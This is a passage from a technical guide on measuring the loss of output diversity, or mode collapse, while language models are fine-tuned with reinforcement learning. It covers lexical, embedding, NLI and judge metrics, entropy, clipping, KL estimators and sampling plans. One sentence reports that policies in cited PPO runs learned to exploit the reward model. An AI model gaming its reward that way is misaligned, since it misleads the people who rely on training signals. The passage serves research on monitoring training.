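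The correction also depends on the size of the set. Liu and colleagues scored 2,000 sentences at a time with a vocabulary of 30,522. At ten tokens a sentence, C is 20,000 and the divisor is about 14,700, which is a substantial adjustment. Sixteen responses to one prompt contain far fewer tokens. The table below uses invented counts of different tokens, which assume that text ten times as long contains four times as many different tokens.

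| | 16 responses of 50 tokens | 16 responses of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens, C | 800 | 8,000 |
| Different tokens, N | 320 | 1,280 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| EAD divisor | 790 | 7,038 |
| EAD | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Distinct-1 falls by 60% and EAD by 55%, so in this example the adjustment removes very little of the length effect. A larger vocabulary would weaken the adjustment further. EAD removes more of the length effect from across-prompt scores, where a single set may hold tens of thousands of tokens. Like distinct-n, EAD cannot recognize paraphrases, because it only rescales a count of n-grams.

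Implementations usually average EAD over n from 1 to 5. Karouzos and colleagues used a version that keeps V at the number of single tokens even when it counts longer phrases. Varied text can then contain more distinct phrases than the formula's expected count, which would give a score above 1, so they cap the score at 1.

A more direct remedy is to cut all responses to the same length before scoring them. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, did this for each prompt when they compared stages of training. They dropped 111 of 300 prompts whose common length was under 50 bytes. Cutting removes the length difference for any metric, but it also leaves later text out of the score, including any stock closing paragraph. For long dialogues, *Cohesive Conversations* (2024) instead applied distinct-n to machine-written summaries. The summaries make the topics clearer,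 but the summariser's own recurring patterns could make varied dialogues look alike.

### Distance between sentence embeddings

The standard semantic metric uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into an embedding. Researchers often call the metric SBERT, after the Sentence-BERT encoder. If eᵢ is the embedding of response i, and cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, then

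D_SBERT = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs

A value near 0 means that the encoder places all the responses close together. The encoder processes each response only once, so 500 prompts with 16 responses each require 8,000 encodings, and comparing the pairs then takes almost no compute. The expected score for a prompt is the same with four sampled responses as with sixteen, whereas distinct-n tends to fall as responses are added.

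Embedding distance typically errs by rating responses as similar because they share a topic, even when they make different points. "Coffee before bed ruins sleep" and "Coffee before bed does not affect sleep" disagree, but an encoder may place them close together because they share a subject and most of their words. Responses to one prompt nearly always share a subject, so a small distance is normal for many prompts. It is more useful to compare the distance with the reference model's distance on the same prompts.

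Long responses add two more problems. An encoder compresses a text of any length into a fixed number of values, 768 for all-mpnet-base-v2, which Karouzos and colleagues used. A sentence that differs between two answers will usually change the embedding less when the answers share ten other sentences. Encoders also limit the length of their input. By default, all-mpnet-base-v2 processes only the first 384 word pieces, so two essays that differ only after that point get identical embeddings. Splitting long responses into passages and comparing those would avoid the cut-off, but it requires deciding which passages to compare with each other.

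### Agreement and contradiction

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) is the source of a diversity metric built on it. In the version of Karouzos and colleagues, a classifier reads each pair of responses in both orders, and

s_ij = P(implies) − P(contradicts), averaged over the two orders

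D_NLI = 1 − average of s_ij over all pairs

The score is 0 when all the responses imply one another, 1 when they are unrelated, and up to 2 when they contradict one another. For the four answers about sleep, an ideal classifier would find one pair with the same meaning and five unrelated pairs, giving 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If the advice about the bedroom replaced the paraphrase, the score would be 1.

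This metric can separate the two opposing claims about coffee, which an embedding may not. But it gives its highest scores to contradiction, which is not always a good kind of variety. If two answers to a factual question contradict each other, at least one is wrong. On a set of contested questions, Karouzos and colleagues found scores above 1 and could not tell whether the model was expressing a range of opinions or being incoherent.

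NLI is also slower than embedding distance. Comparing sixteen responses to one prompt takes 240 classifier runs, or 120,000 for 500 prompts, even with only one sentence pair per comparison. NLI classifiers learn mostly from single sentences, so they are poorly suited to whole answers. Kirk and colleagues sampled sentences from each response, while Karouzos and colleagues compared sentences in the same position. With the second method, an extra opening line in one answer shifts every later comparison by one, so two answers that make the same points can look unrelated.

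### The Vendi score

An average distance of 0.12 is hard to picture. The Vendi score expresses diversity as an effective number of different responses, from 1 when all are identical to K when all are completely dissimilar. Its calculation starts from a K × K table of similarities, with ones on the diagonal. Dividing the table by K and finding its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K gives K numbers that add up to one and show how the content of the set spreads over separate directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

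Vendi = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

If every pair among 16 responses has a similarity of 0.88, the average distance is 0.12. The similarity table has one eigenvalue of 1 + 15 × 0.88 = 14.2 and fifteen of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. Dividing by 16 gives one eigenvalue of 0.8875 and fifteen of 0.0075. The large one contributes 0.106 to the entropy and the fifteen small ones together contribute 0.550, for a total of 0.656. The 16 samples therefore count as exp(0.656), or about 1.93, effective responses.

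Karouzos and colleagues report almost the same pair of values for their post-trained models, with an average distance of about 0.12 and a Vendi score of about 1.8. They warn that the agreement is not independent confirmation, because both figures come from the same embeddings. Any error in the encoder affects both.

The phrase "effective number" can also mislead. Most of the entropy in the example comes from the fifteen small eigenvalues, that is, from slight differences between near-identical responses. Compare two sets of 16 with the same average distance of 0.125:

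- In one, every pair has a similarity of 0.875. The Vendi score is 1.97.
- In the other, 15 responses are identical and the sixteenth has nothing in common with them. The Vendi score is 1.26.

Only the set with the lower score contains two clearly different answers. A Vendi score near 2 may therefore mean that the model gave one answer in 16 slightly different versions. For a given average similarity, the score is highest when all pairs are equally similar, so small random differences in wording raise it.

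*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses a simpler effective number, one divided by the expected similarity of two independent responses. With the pairwise similarities here, this number is 1.14 for both sets, so it cannot tell them apart, but trivial differences inflate it less easily. The two formulas give 1.97 and 1.14 for the same 16 responses, so effective numbers from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same formula and encoder.

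### Grouping responses into distinct answers

Another approach is to ask a model whether two responses amount to the same answer, group the matching responses, and count the groups. This gives three groups for the sleep example. One can also report the chance that two responses fall into the same group, which depends less on the number of samples.

Khoriaty and colleagues describe NoveltyBench, a benchmark for varied output that uses a classifier trained to recognise responses that serve the same function, then counts the different ones among k samples. They put the classifier's accuracy at 79%. Errors on individual pairs can noticeably distort the count. Suppose a fully collapsed policy gives 16 equivalent responses, and a judge compares each new response with one member of every existing group. If the judge wrongly labels an equivalent pair as different one time in five, and its errors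 are independent, it will find about 2.3 groups on average instead of one. The same judge would also merge some answers that differ, making a varied policy look less varied than it is.

"The same answer" also needs a definition. Two different proofs of a theorem count as the same answer only if the method doesn't matter. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) therefore gives its model judges separate instructions for different kinds of task. This flexibility is a judge's main advantage over an encoder, which applies one built-in measure of similarity to every task. But changing the instructions or the judge model can shift the score even when the policy stays the same, so a team needs to choose both before training starts and keep them unchanged.

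Judges require the most compute of these options. With 16 responses per prompt, comparing all pairs takes up to 120 calls per prompt, or 60,000 for 500 prompts. Sorting all 16 responses at once takes one call per prompt, but the judge then has to distinguish them in a single reading.

### How well the metrics agree with people

Much of the later work on diversity metrics builds on a test by Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, as different in content as possible. The same workers then picked one of their responses and reworded it five times. This gave each prompt one set with varied content and one with only varied wording, and a good metric should score the first set higher. The table shows the percentage of sets each metric classified correctly with the best possible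 threshold, where guessing would get 50%.

| | Story endings | Replies to Reddit comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Ratings by other people | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embedding distance clearly beat distinct-n and came close to human raters, at least on these short texts. In a separate test, Tevet and Berant varied a model's sampling temperature and checked which scores changed with it. Distinct-n tracked temperature better than human ratings did. They concluded that temperature mainly changes wording, so a rise in distinct-n at a higher temperature is weak evidence of new ideas.

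Kirk and colleagues cite this study as showing that all three of their metrics (EAD, SBERT and NLI) agree well with human judgements of diversity. The study supports that claim for sentence embeddings, but it found rather weak agreement on content for distinct-n and did not test NLI diversity, which dates from 2022.

Liu and colleagues compared EAD with crowd workers' ratings of replies from ten dialogue systems. On one dataset, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for distinct-1. On another, it was 0.65 for EAD and 0.62 for distinct-1. With only ten systems, these differences could easily be due to chance. The systems' replies averaged 8 to 11 words, so the study hardly tests EAD's correction for length.

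Human ratings of diversity are also imperfect. In Tevet and Berant's pilot work, raters gave low diversity scores to sets of responses that were varied but poor in quality, so the researchers had raters judge quality first and then told them to ignore it. Raters also struggled with more than ten responses at once, so human ratings of whole sets of 16 are unlikely to be reliable.

Recent validations mostly confirm the ranking of the metrics, but the results vary widely between tasks. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* compared four general-purpose metrics with the majority vote of human annotators on eight kinds of task. Embedding distance had the highest rank correlation on seven of them, with values from 0.43 to 0.82. Vocabulary diversity ranged from 0.25 to 0.70, and NoveltyBench's grouping from 0.13 to 0.73. When average ratings replaced the majority vote, the lowest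 value for embedding distance was only 0.09. A metric that works well on one kind of prompt may be nearly useless on another, so it is worth checking by hand on a few dozen sets of responses to one's own prompts.

Khoriaty and colleagues proposed a diversity metric that does not use embeddings. It measures how improbable a response is under a base language model, given the other responses to the same prompt, in bits per byte, and multiplies this by a term that penalises incoherent text. If the responses repeat one another, the last one is easy to predict and the score is low. Sentence-BERT, which is older and simpler, is still the better default. It outperformed the new metric on all nine tasks in Tevet and Berant's data, even though the researchers chose the metric's formula after seeing its results on that data. The metric's highest accuracy was 85%, on a task where Sentence-BERT reached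 90%.

The evidence for model judges is encouraging but more limited. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model judge labelled stories by genre, style and tone, among other things. It agreed with people 89.9% of the time overall, while people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. People agreed less on the diversity labels than on the quality labels. The judge scored slightly higher than individual people there, partly because it was compared with the annotators' combined verdict, which is less noisy than any one person's.

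*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. A judge and a group of people scored how strongly they considered one model's responses more diverse than another's. The paper describes the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the 18 pairs in its table have a correlation of only about 0.41. The judge and the people did agree on which model was more diverse for most prompts, so this judge seems good enough to compare two models overall but not to identify the prompts whose responses have narrowed most.

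Some studies use a language model's ratings as the standard for testing diversity metrics. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* did so because human ratings are costly and raters mix up quality with variety, and then had people evaluate the model's ratings. Khoriaty and colleagues object to a similar practice in NoveltyBench because a high correlation may only show that two models agree with each other. That objection seems right, especially when the metric and the standard come from related models. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), judge, embedding and n-gram scores for diversity correlated moderately with one another (0.55 to 0.67), and the judge and n-gram scores agreed least.

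### Choosing metrics for a task

Code needs separate treatment, because a change of variable names alters the text but not the program, and NLI has no sensible meaning for it. Karouzos and colleagues parse each program into a syntax tree, which represents its structure without spacing or comments. They collect all subtrees up to a height of four and compute, for each pair of programs,

D_AST = 1 − |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ|

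where Sᵢ is the collection of subtrees from program i. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* instead counts the edits that turn one tree into the other. Either method can treat a loop and its one-line equivalent as different solutions. Karouzos and colleagues include only programs that pass their tests, since otherwise a wide range of bugs would count as diversity. The drawback is that the set of programs changes as the policy improves, so a monitor should plot the pass rate next to the diversity score.

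For prose, embedding distance is best supported by human evidence, and a lexical score takes little enough compute to run alongside it. If only the lexical score falls, the wording has become more uniform or the responses have become longer. If only the embedding distance falls, the model may be expressing fewer ideas in equally varied words. The suggestions below are based on each metric's strengths and errors, and the one for long chat answers is supported by the least human evidence.

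| Task | Main metric | Useful addition | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries | SBERT distance between summaries of the same text | EAD, for wording | All summaries share a topic, so distances are small from the start |
| Long chat answers | SBERT distance after cutting responses to equal length | Judge grouping on a small sample of prompts; METEOR similarity across prompts, for stock phrases | Changes in length, and differences after the cut |
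| Creative writing | Judge grouping by plot, genre and tone | SBERT distance on every prompt, as a cheaper check | People disagree about what makes two stories different |
| Code | Syntax-tree distance between programs that pass the tests | Distance between embeddings from an encoder trained on code | Different trees can implement the same algorithm |

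## Reading the signals already in the training log

At each training step, the trainer samples responses, computes each token's probability under the policy and usually under the reference model, and scores the responses. A team can use this batch to calculate policy entropy, KL divergence, the spread of rewards, response length and the share of identical responses without generating more text. None of these signals directly measures how much the responses vary in meaning.

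A trainer may not log all of these signals. The *PPO Trainer* documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, lists entropy, KL divergence and mean reward among its metrics. It does not list reward spread, response length or duplicates, so teams have to add those.

### Three metrics from 2023

An early proposal for using these signals came from Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with ordinary PPO. The loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses correspondingly better. After comparing good and bad runs, they recommended watching perplexity, response length and KL divergence from the supervised model rather than loss and reward.

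Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so 0.5 nats per token is a perplexity of 1.65. Collapsed models produced longer responses at lower perplexity. The reward model may have contributed to the extra length. In the Chinese test pairs where its scores differed most from human preferences, it gave higher scores to notably longer answers, some with invented facts.

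Zheng and colleagues use "pattern collapse" to mean both overoptimisation and a narrowing of the outputs, and their three metrics do not separate the two. Length and perplexity also changed in much the same way early in training under every method they tried, including those that later stayed stable, so early changes in these metrics are poor evidence that a run is failing.

### Token entropy and whole-response entropy

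Token entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. At position t of a response,

H_t = −Σ π(a | x, y_<t) log π(a | x, y_<t)

where y_<t is the text so far and the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. Whole-response entropy applies the same formula to complete responses:

H(x) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x)

No one can sum over all possible responses, but the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Whole-response entropy therefore equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a sampled response. There are two ways to estimate it:

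- Add up −log π for the tokens that the policy actually sampled, and average over responses.
- Compute H_t at each position from the full next-token distribution, add up the results, and average over responses.

The negative log-probability of the sampled token and the entropy computed from the full token distribution are both correct on average, but the first is noisier. If the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. The sampled value is 0.11 nine times in ten and 2.30 the rest of the time.

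Dividing by length gives entropy per token, but the order of averaging changes the result. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages within each response first, then across responses. Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens averaging 1.0 nat per token and another of 900 tokens averaging 0.2. The paper's method gives 0.6 nats per token, whereas pooling all 1,000 tokens gives 0.28.

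Temperature also changes the logged entropy. At a temperature of 0.7, the default in TRL's PPO trainer, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.96 and 0.04, and the entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.17 nats. Entropy values from two runs are comparable only if both runs use the same temperature.

### How response length distorts entropy

TRL's documentation describes its `objective/entropy` metric as a "mean token-level entropy proxy", which sounds like an average per token. The formula beside it is `(-logprobs).sum(1).mean()`, which adds up the tokens in each response and then averages over responses. The documentation that Hugging Face provides for version 1.9.0 has the same definition. The metric therefore estimates whole-response entropy, and it depends heavily on length:

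| | Tokens per response | Entropy per token (nats) | Logged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Later checkpoint | 400 | 0.3 | 120 |

The logged value rises by 20% while entropy per token falls by 40%. The logged sum is a valid estimate of whole-response entropy, which rises because longer responses have more places to vary. But anyone who mistakes the sum for a per-token average will think the policy has become less predictable at each step.

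TRL also logs `policy/entropy_avg`, an average computed from the full next-token distributions during the updates. The documentation calls the two metrics "intentionally different" because the policy changes during those updates. Their scales also differ because `policy/entropy_avg` is an average, while the other metric is a sum over tokens.

Dividing entropy by response length does not completely remove the effect of length. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of plausible next steps and found that it often falls as a response goes on. Suppose the first 100 tokens of a response average 0.6 nats and all later tokens average 0.2. If responses grow from 200 to 400 tokens during training, entropy per token falls from 0.4 to 0.3 nats, although the policy is no more predictable at any given position. Comparing the same positions at every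 checkpoint, such as the first 100 tokens, avoids this problem but ignores the rest of the response.

### Low token entropy with varied meanings, and the reverse

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) distinguishes the diversity of token-level predictions from the diversity of generated outputs. It found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently, so a change in one does not reliably indicate a change in the other.

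An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Two policies write stories of 200 tokens:

- The first policy picks one of ten plots at random in its opening words, and every later token follows with certainty. Its whole-response entropy is log 10, or 2.3 nats, which is 0.012 nats per token.
- The second policy always tells the same story, but at 20 points it picks at random between two synonyms. Its whole-response entropy is 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats, which is 0.069 nats per token.

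The second policy has six times the entropy of the first but produces only one plot. Entropy can therefore stay steady while outputs become more alike in meaning, so detecting that loss of diversity requires embeddings or a judge.

### Clipping as a cause of falling entropy

Entropy can fall even when the reward contains no information, because of a safeguard in the policy update. PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from one batch of responses. For each token they track ρ, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the batch was sampled, and they maximise

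min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A )

where A is the advantage and clip() keeps ρ between the two bounds. Once a token with a positive advantage passes the upper bound, the objective stops pushing its probability up. Once a token with a negative advantage passes the lower bound, the objective stops pushing it down.

With both ε values at 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 gets no further upward push once it passes 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 can't reach the upper bound, because a probability of 1 gives a ratio of only 1.11. The upper bound therefore limits increases for unlikely tokens but not for the most likely one, which lowers entropy. The lower bound mostly keeps unlikely tokens from falling further, which raises entropy. *CE-GPPO* (2025) reports that most tokens outside the bounds have low probability.

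In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on random rewards. With both clipping bounds at the usual 0.2, the upper bound had the larger effect and entropy fell, even with a KL term in the loss. In a separate test with real rewards, they copied a model after one update and changed only the clipping in the next update. The upper bound lowered entropy about three times as much as the lower bound raised it.

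The direction of the effect depends on the policy already favouring one token at most positions. In one of their models, a single token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When training started from random weights, with all tokens about equally likely, clipping had little effect on entropy. Entropy can also change without clipping. In simulations with uninformative rewards, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that it grew if the policy started out sufficiently skewed towards one choice.

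Entropy can also fall without clipping. Xu and colleagues compared GRPO with a variant that makes only one update per batch, so every ratio is 1 and clipping never takes effect. Entropy per token fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero in both, mostly in the first 50 steps. Park and colleagues also found that, with the upper clipping bound switched off, real rewards reduced entropy and random rewards increased it.

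A fall in entropy caused by clipping can still do harm. Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 15 combinations of clipping bounds and found that entropy correlated strongly with the chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts, but had no clear relation to average accuracy. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems lost entropy steadily with both bounds at 0.2. Raising the upper bound to 0.28 stopped the decline and greatly improved test accuracy.

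All these language-model experiments used verifiable or random rewards. The clipping rule is the same in PPO with a learned reward model, so the direction of the effect should carry over, but its size may not. Changing the bounds or the number of updates per batch can shift entropy, so teams should keep both fixed when they compare runs. TRL logs the overall fraction of clipped updates, but separate counts for each bound would be more useful because the two bounds have opposite effects.

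### What KL divergence leaves out

KL divergence from the reference model combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ −log π_ref(y|x) ] − H(x)

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average negative log-probability of the policy's responses under the reference model, minus the policy's whole-response entropy. Suppose the first term is 110 nats and the entropy is 100, so the KL is 10. If both fall by 10 nats, the KL is still 10, although the policy has narrowed onto text that is more likely under the reference model. A KL chart alone would not show this change, so a team should plot entropy beside it.

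TRL's `objective/kl` measures the policy's divergence from the reference model. `policy/approxkl_avg` compares consecutive versions of the policy, so it can stay small even when many small updates have moved the policy far from where it started.

Trainers estimate KL from sampled tokens, and the estimator affects the reading. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common ones. With r as the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy,

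K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 and K3 are both correct on average for tokens sampled from the current policy. Only K1 can be negative for a single token. Shah and colleagues note that K3 has lower variance and that many implementations use it for this reason. That advantage can disappear as the policy collapses. The table below shows a choice between two tokens, A and B, to which the reference model assigns equal probability.

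| Policy's probability of A | True KL | K1 if A / if B | K3 if A / if B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.18 / −0.22 | 0.016 / 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.59 / −1.61 | 0.14 / 2.39 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.69 / −6.21 | 0.19 / 493 |

K3 is far more precise than K1 near the reference model but much worse in the bottom row. There, about nine out of ten batches of 100 tokens contain no B, and K3 averages 0.19 when the true value is 0.69. A single B raises that average to 5.1. K1 averages 0.69 without a B and 0.62 with one. A K3 chart with low values and sudden spikes may therefore come from a policy that has nearly ruled out some of the reference model's choices.

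The choice of KL estimator can also change what the model learns. PPO-style RLHF usually subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, while GRPO usually puts K3 directly in the loss. Shah and colleagues trained models on mathematics with verifiable rewards and found that K1 in the reward led to lower policy entropy than K3 in the loss, but better test results in mathematics and other subjects. Their entropy measurements did not explain the better results. Two KL penalties with the same nominal target can therefore produce different entropy curves, and the run with lower entropy is not necessarily worse.

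### Reward spread and groups with identical rewards

The spread of rewards across a batch combines differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. If every response to one prompt scores 0 and every response to another scores 4, the batch has a standard deviation of 2, even if the policy repeated a single answer to each prompt. Measuring the spread among responses to one prompt removes the differences between prompts, but it still measures quality rather than content. This spread can also grow as a run fails. In the PPO runs of Zheng and colleagues, the rewards developed a long tail as the policy learned to exploit the reward model.

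This spread within a group has a direct effect on learning in GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage as

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all the rewards are the same, every numerator is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. A KL penalty in the loss can still change the policy.

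With verifiable rewards, groups in which every response earns the same reward become common as the policy improves. If each of eight responses has an independent 50% chance of being correct, fewer than 1% of groups have identical rewards. At 90% the figure is 43%, and at 99% it is 92%. A rising share of these groups means that the prompts have become too easy, or too hard if all the answers are wrong. It isn't evidence that the policy has collapsed, because correct answers earn the same reward whether or not they differ.

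A learned reward model rarely gives different texts exactly the same score, so identical rewards across a group usually mean identical responses. Near-ties are a bigger problem because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. Scores of 2.30, 2.30, 2.31 and 2.31 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 1, 2 and 2. A group of almost identical responses can therefore update the policy as strongly as a varied group, based on differences that may be only reward-model noise. Some variants of GRPO leave out this division. PPO usually estimates advantages with a separate value model rather than a group average, so a tie between responses does not stop learning in the same way.

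### Identical responses

A team can measure the share of identical responses by counting the pairs of responses to the same prompt whose text matches exactly. This requires at least two responses per prompt, which GRPO always samples but a PPO run may not.

The exact-match test is useful for short outputs but fairly insensitive for long ones. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so we expect one matching pair when the chance that any two responses match is 1 in 28. A policy with N equally likely responses has a match probability of 1/N and a whole-response entropy of log N. For N = 28, that entropy is 3.3 nats, or less than 0.02 nats per token in a 200-token response. A policy that always tells the same story but chooses randomly between two synonyms in 20 places has over a million equally likely versions and would almost never produce an exact match.

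Duplicates among long answers to an open-ended prompt are strong evidence of collapse, but finding none is very weak evidence of variety. Duplicates are normal and often desirable among short factual answers, so it is more useful to compare their rate with the reference model's on the same prompts. Counting matches in only the first 20 tokens makes the test more sensitive to stock openings, but misses responses that begin differently and then make the same points.

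## Sampling responses and setting an alarm threshold

The training log has no direct measure of variety in meaning, so a diversity monitor needs samples of its own. The team settles the prompts, settings and metrics before training, then repeats the same measurement at every checkpoint:

1. Choose prompts that training does not use, and group them by task.
2. Fix the decoding settings, which determine how the sampler picks each token from the model's probabilities.
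3. At each checkpoint, sample K responses to every prompt.
4. Compute the diversity metrics for each prompt and across prompts.
5. Subtract the reference model's score on the same prompt, and average the differences within each task group.
6. Store the texts as well as the scores.

If a team stores the texts, it can apply a new metric to old checkpoints and measure how much noise a model judge adds. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had a judge label the same 600 replies twice, and 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. Kaplan was measuring traits such as willingness to comply with harmful requests, not diversity, but separating a real change from sampling noise is the same statistical problem in both cases.

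### Choosing the prompts

An average over all prompts can hide a change in one kind of task. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven traits did not change, although two of them shifted clearly. Karouzos and colleagues scored each of their 15 tasks separately, using 500 prompts for most of them.

Prompts that are variants of one another provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. In a hypothetical set of 100 story prompts, made from 20 templates with five prompts each, suppose changes in diversity have a correlation of 0.5 within a template. The variance of the average is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for unrelated prompts, so the 100 prompts provide about as much information as 33 unrelated ones. The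 simplest remedy is to average the scores within each template and use the number of templates as the sample size.

### Two scores from the same samples

Let O_{i,t} be the K responses to prompt i at checkpoint t, and let O_{i,ref} be the reference model's responses. For a metric D, the change in per-prompt diversity is

d_{i,t} = D(O_{i,t}) − D(O_{i,ref}),  averaged over N prompts: P_t = (1/N) Σ d_{i,t}

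The change in across-prompt diversity uses one response y to each prompt:

A_t = D(y_{1,t}, …, y_{N,t}) − D(y_{1,ref}, …, y_{N,ref})

P_t detects a policy that keeps giving the same answer to the same prompt. A_t may hardly change in that case if the answers differ from prompt to prompt. A_t detects a policy that gives similar answers whatever the prompt. For example, if a policy answered every story prompt with one of the same ten stories, sixteen responses to a single prompt would still look varied, but responses to different prompts would overlap far more than the reference model's.

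With K = 16, the same samples can be split into 16 sets of one response per prompt. Averaging A_t over all 16 sets makes the score less noisy without generating more responses.

The noise in A_t should be estimated with a bootstrap, because A_t is not an average over prompts. The bootstrap draws N prompts with replacement, recomputes A_t, and repeats both steps a few thousand times. Each recomputation should leave out pairs in which a prompt is matched with itself, because they would falsely raise the measured similarity.

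### Decoding settings

Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling with top-p 0.95, which samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches 0.95.

The second combination can remove variety that the policy still has. If a position has two possible tokens and the likelier one has a probability of 0.9, a temperature of 0.6 raises that to 0.975. If the sampler applies the temperature first, this token alone exceeds the 0.95 cutoff and the other one never appears. The same happens whenever the likelier token's original probability is above about 0.85. A monitor with these settings would therefore show a sudden loss of variety as that probability rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but no further change as it rose to 0.999.

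Sampling at temperature 1 without a cut-off is better for an alarm, because the samples then follow the policy's own probabilities. If users will get different settings, those are also worth running at a few checkpoints.

The sampling settings must stay the same throughout. Karouzos and colleagues compared their settings with the temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.7 recommended for the base model. Under their settings, the base model's embedding distance was 11% lower on average and its EAD was 18% lower. Embedding distance rose 10% on one set of news summaries but fell 32% on one set of short Python problems, so no single correction factor would make results from the two settings comparable.

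Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions. The objection is even stronger for diversity, since a lower temperature removes some of the diversity being measured. Fixing the random seed does not help much either. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls it brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. A policy in training is a different model at each checkpoint.

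For models that can reason before answering, the reasoning mode is also a setting. Kaplan fine-tuned one such model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest looked unchanged, but with reasoning off it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often than a model trained only on correct advice. Diversity may not react in the same way, but a team should still use the same reasoning mode for all the responses it compares. It also has to decide whether to score the reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues removed it, so their scores describe only final answers.

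### Reusing training rollouts

The trainer already generates responses, called rollouts, and scoring them could give a diversity reading at every step without generating any more. However, the prompts change from batch to batch, so each reading mixes changes in the policy with changes in the prompts. The base model of Karouzos and colleagues had an embedding distance of 0.54 on story prompts and 0.15 on algebra problems. If a tenth of a batch's prompts were switched from algebra to stories, the average would rise by about 0.04 even if the policy stayed the same.

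The alarm should use fresh samples on the held-out prompts rather than training rollouts. Rollouts use the training temperature, come from prompts the policy is being trained on and, under PPO, may include only one response per prompt. They are still useful for deciding when to run an extra check.

### How many prompts and responses

Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. At that scale, each checkpoint requires 8,000 responses and, for a pairwise metric, 60,000 comparisons. Twenty checkpoints require 160,000 responses and 1.2 million comparisons.

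The overhead of this monitoring depends on the run. In a hypothetical run that generates 512 responses per step, with a check every 100 steps, monitoring adds about 16% to the number of responses generated. Cutting the prompts to 100 reduces this to 3%, with 1,600 responses and 12,000 comparisons per checkpoint.

For a fixed number of responses, a team can choose more prompts or more responses per prompt. The variance of the average difference, adapted from a formula by Miller, is

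Var(P_t) = ( ω² + s² ) / N

where ω is the standard deviation of the true change from one prompt to another, and s is the sampling noise in the difference for one prompt. More prompts reduce the effect of both, while more responses per prompt reduce only s.

How fast s² falls as K grows depends on the responses. If a few are very different from the rest, each of them affects every pair it belongs to, and s² falls roughly as 1/K. If all responses are about equally similar to one another, s² falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2. The table compares the two cases for 8,000 responses, with invented values of ω = 0.06 and, at K = 16, s = 0.08. Each entry is the half-width of a 95% band, explained below.

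| Prompts × responses | If s² falls as 1/K | If s² falls with the number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 × 4 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 × 8 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 500 × 16 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 125 × 64 | 0.013 | 0.011 |

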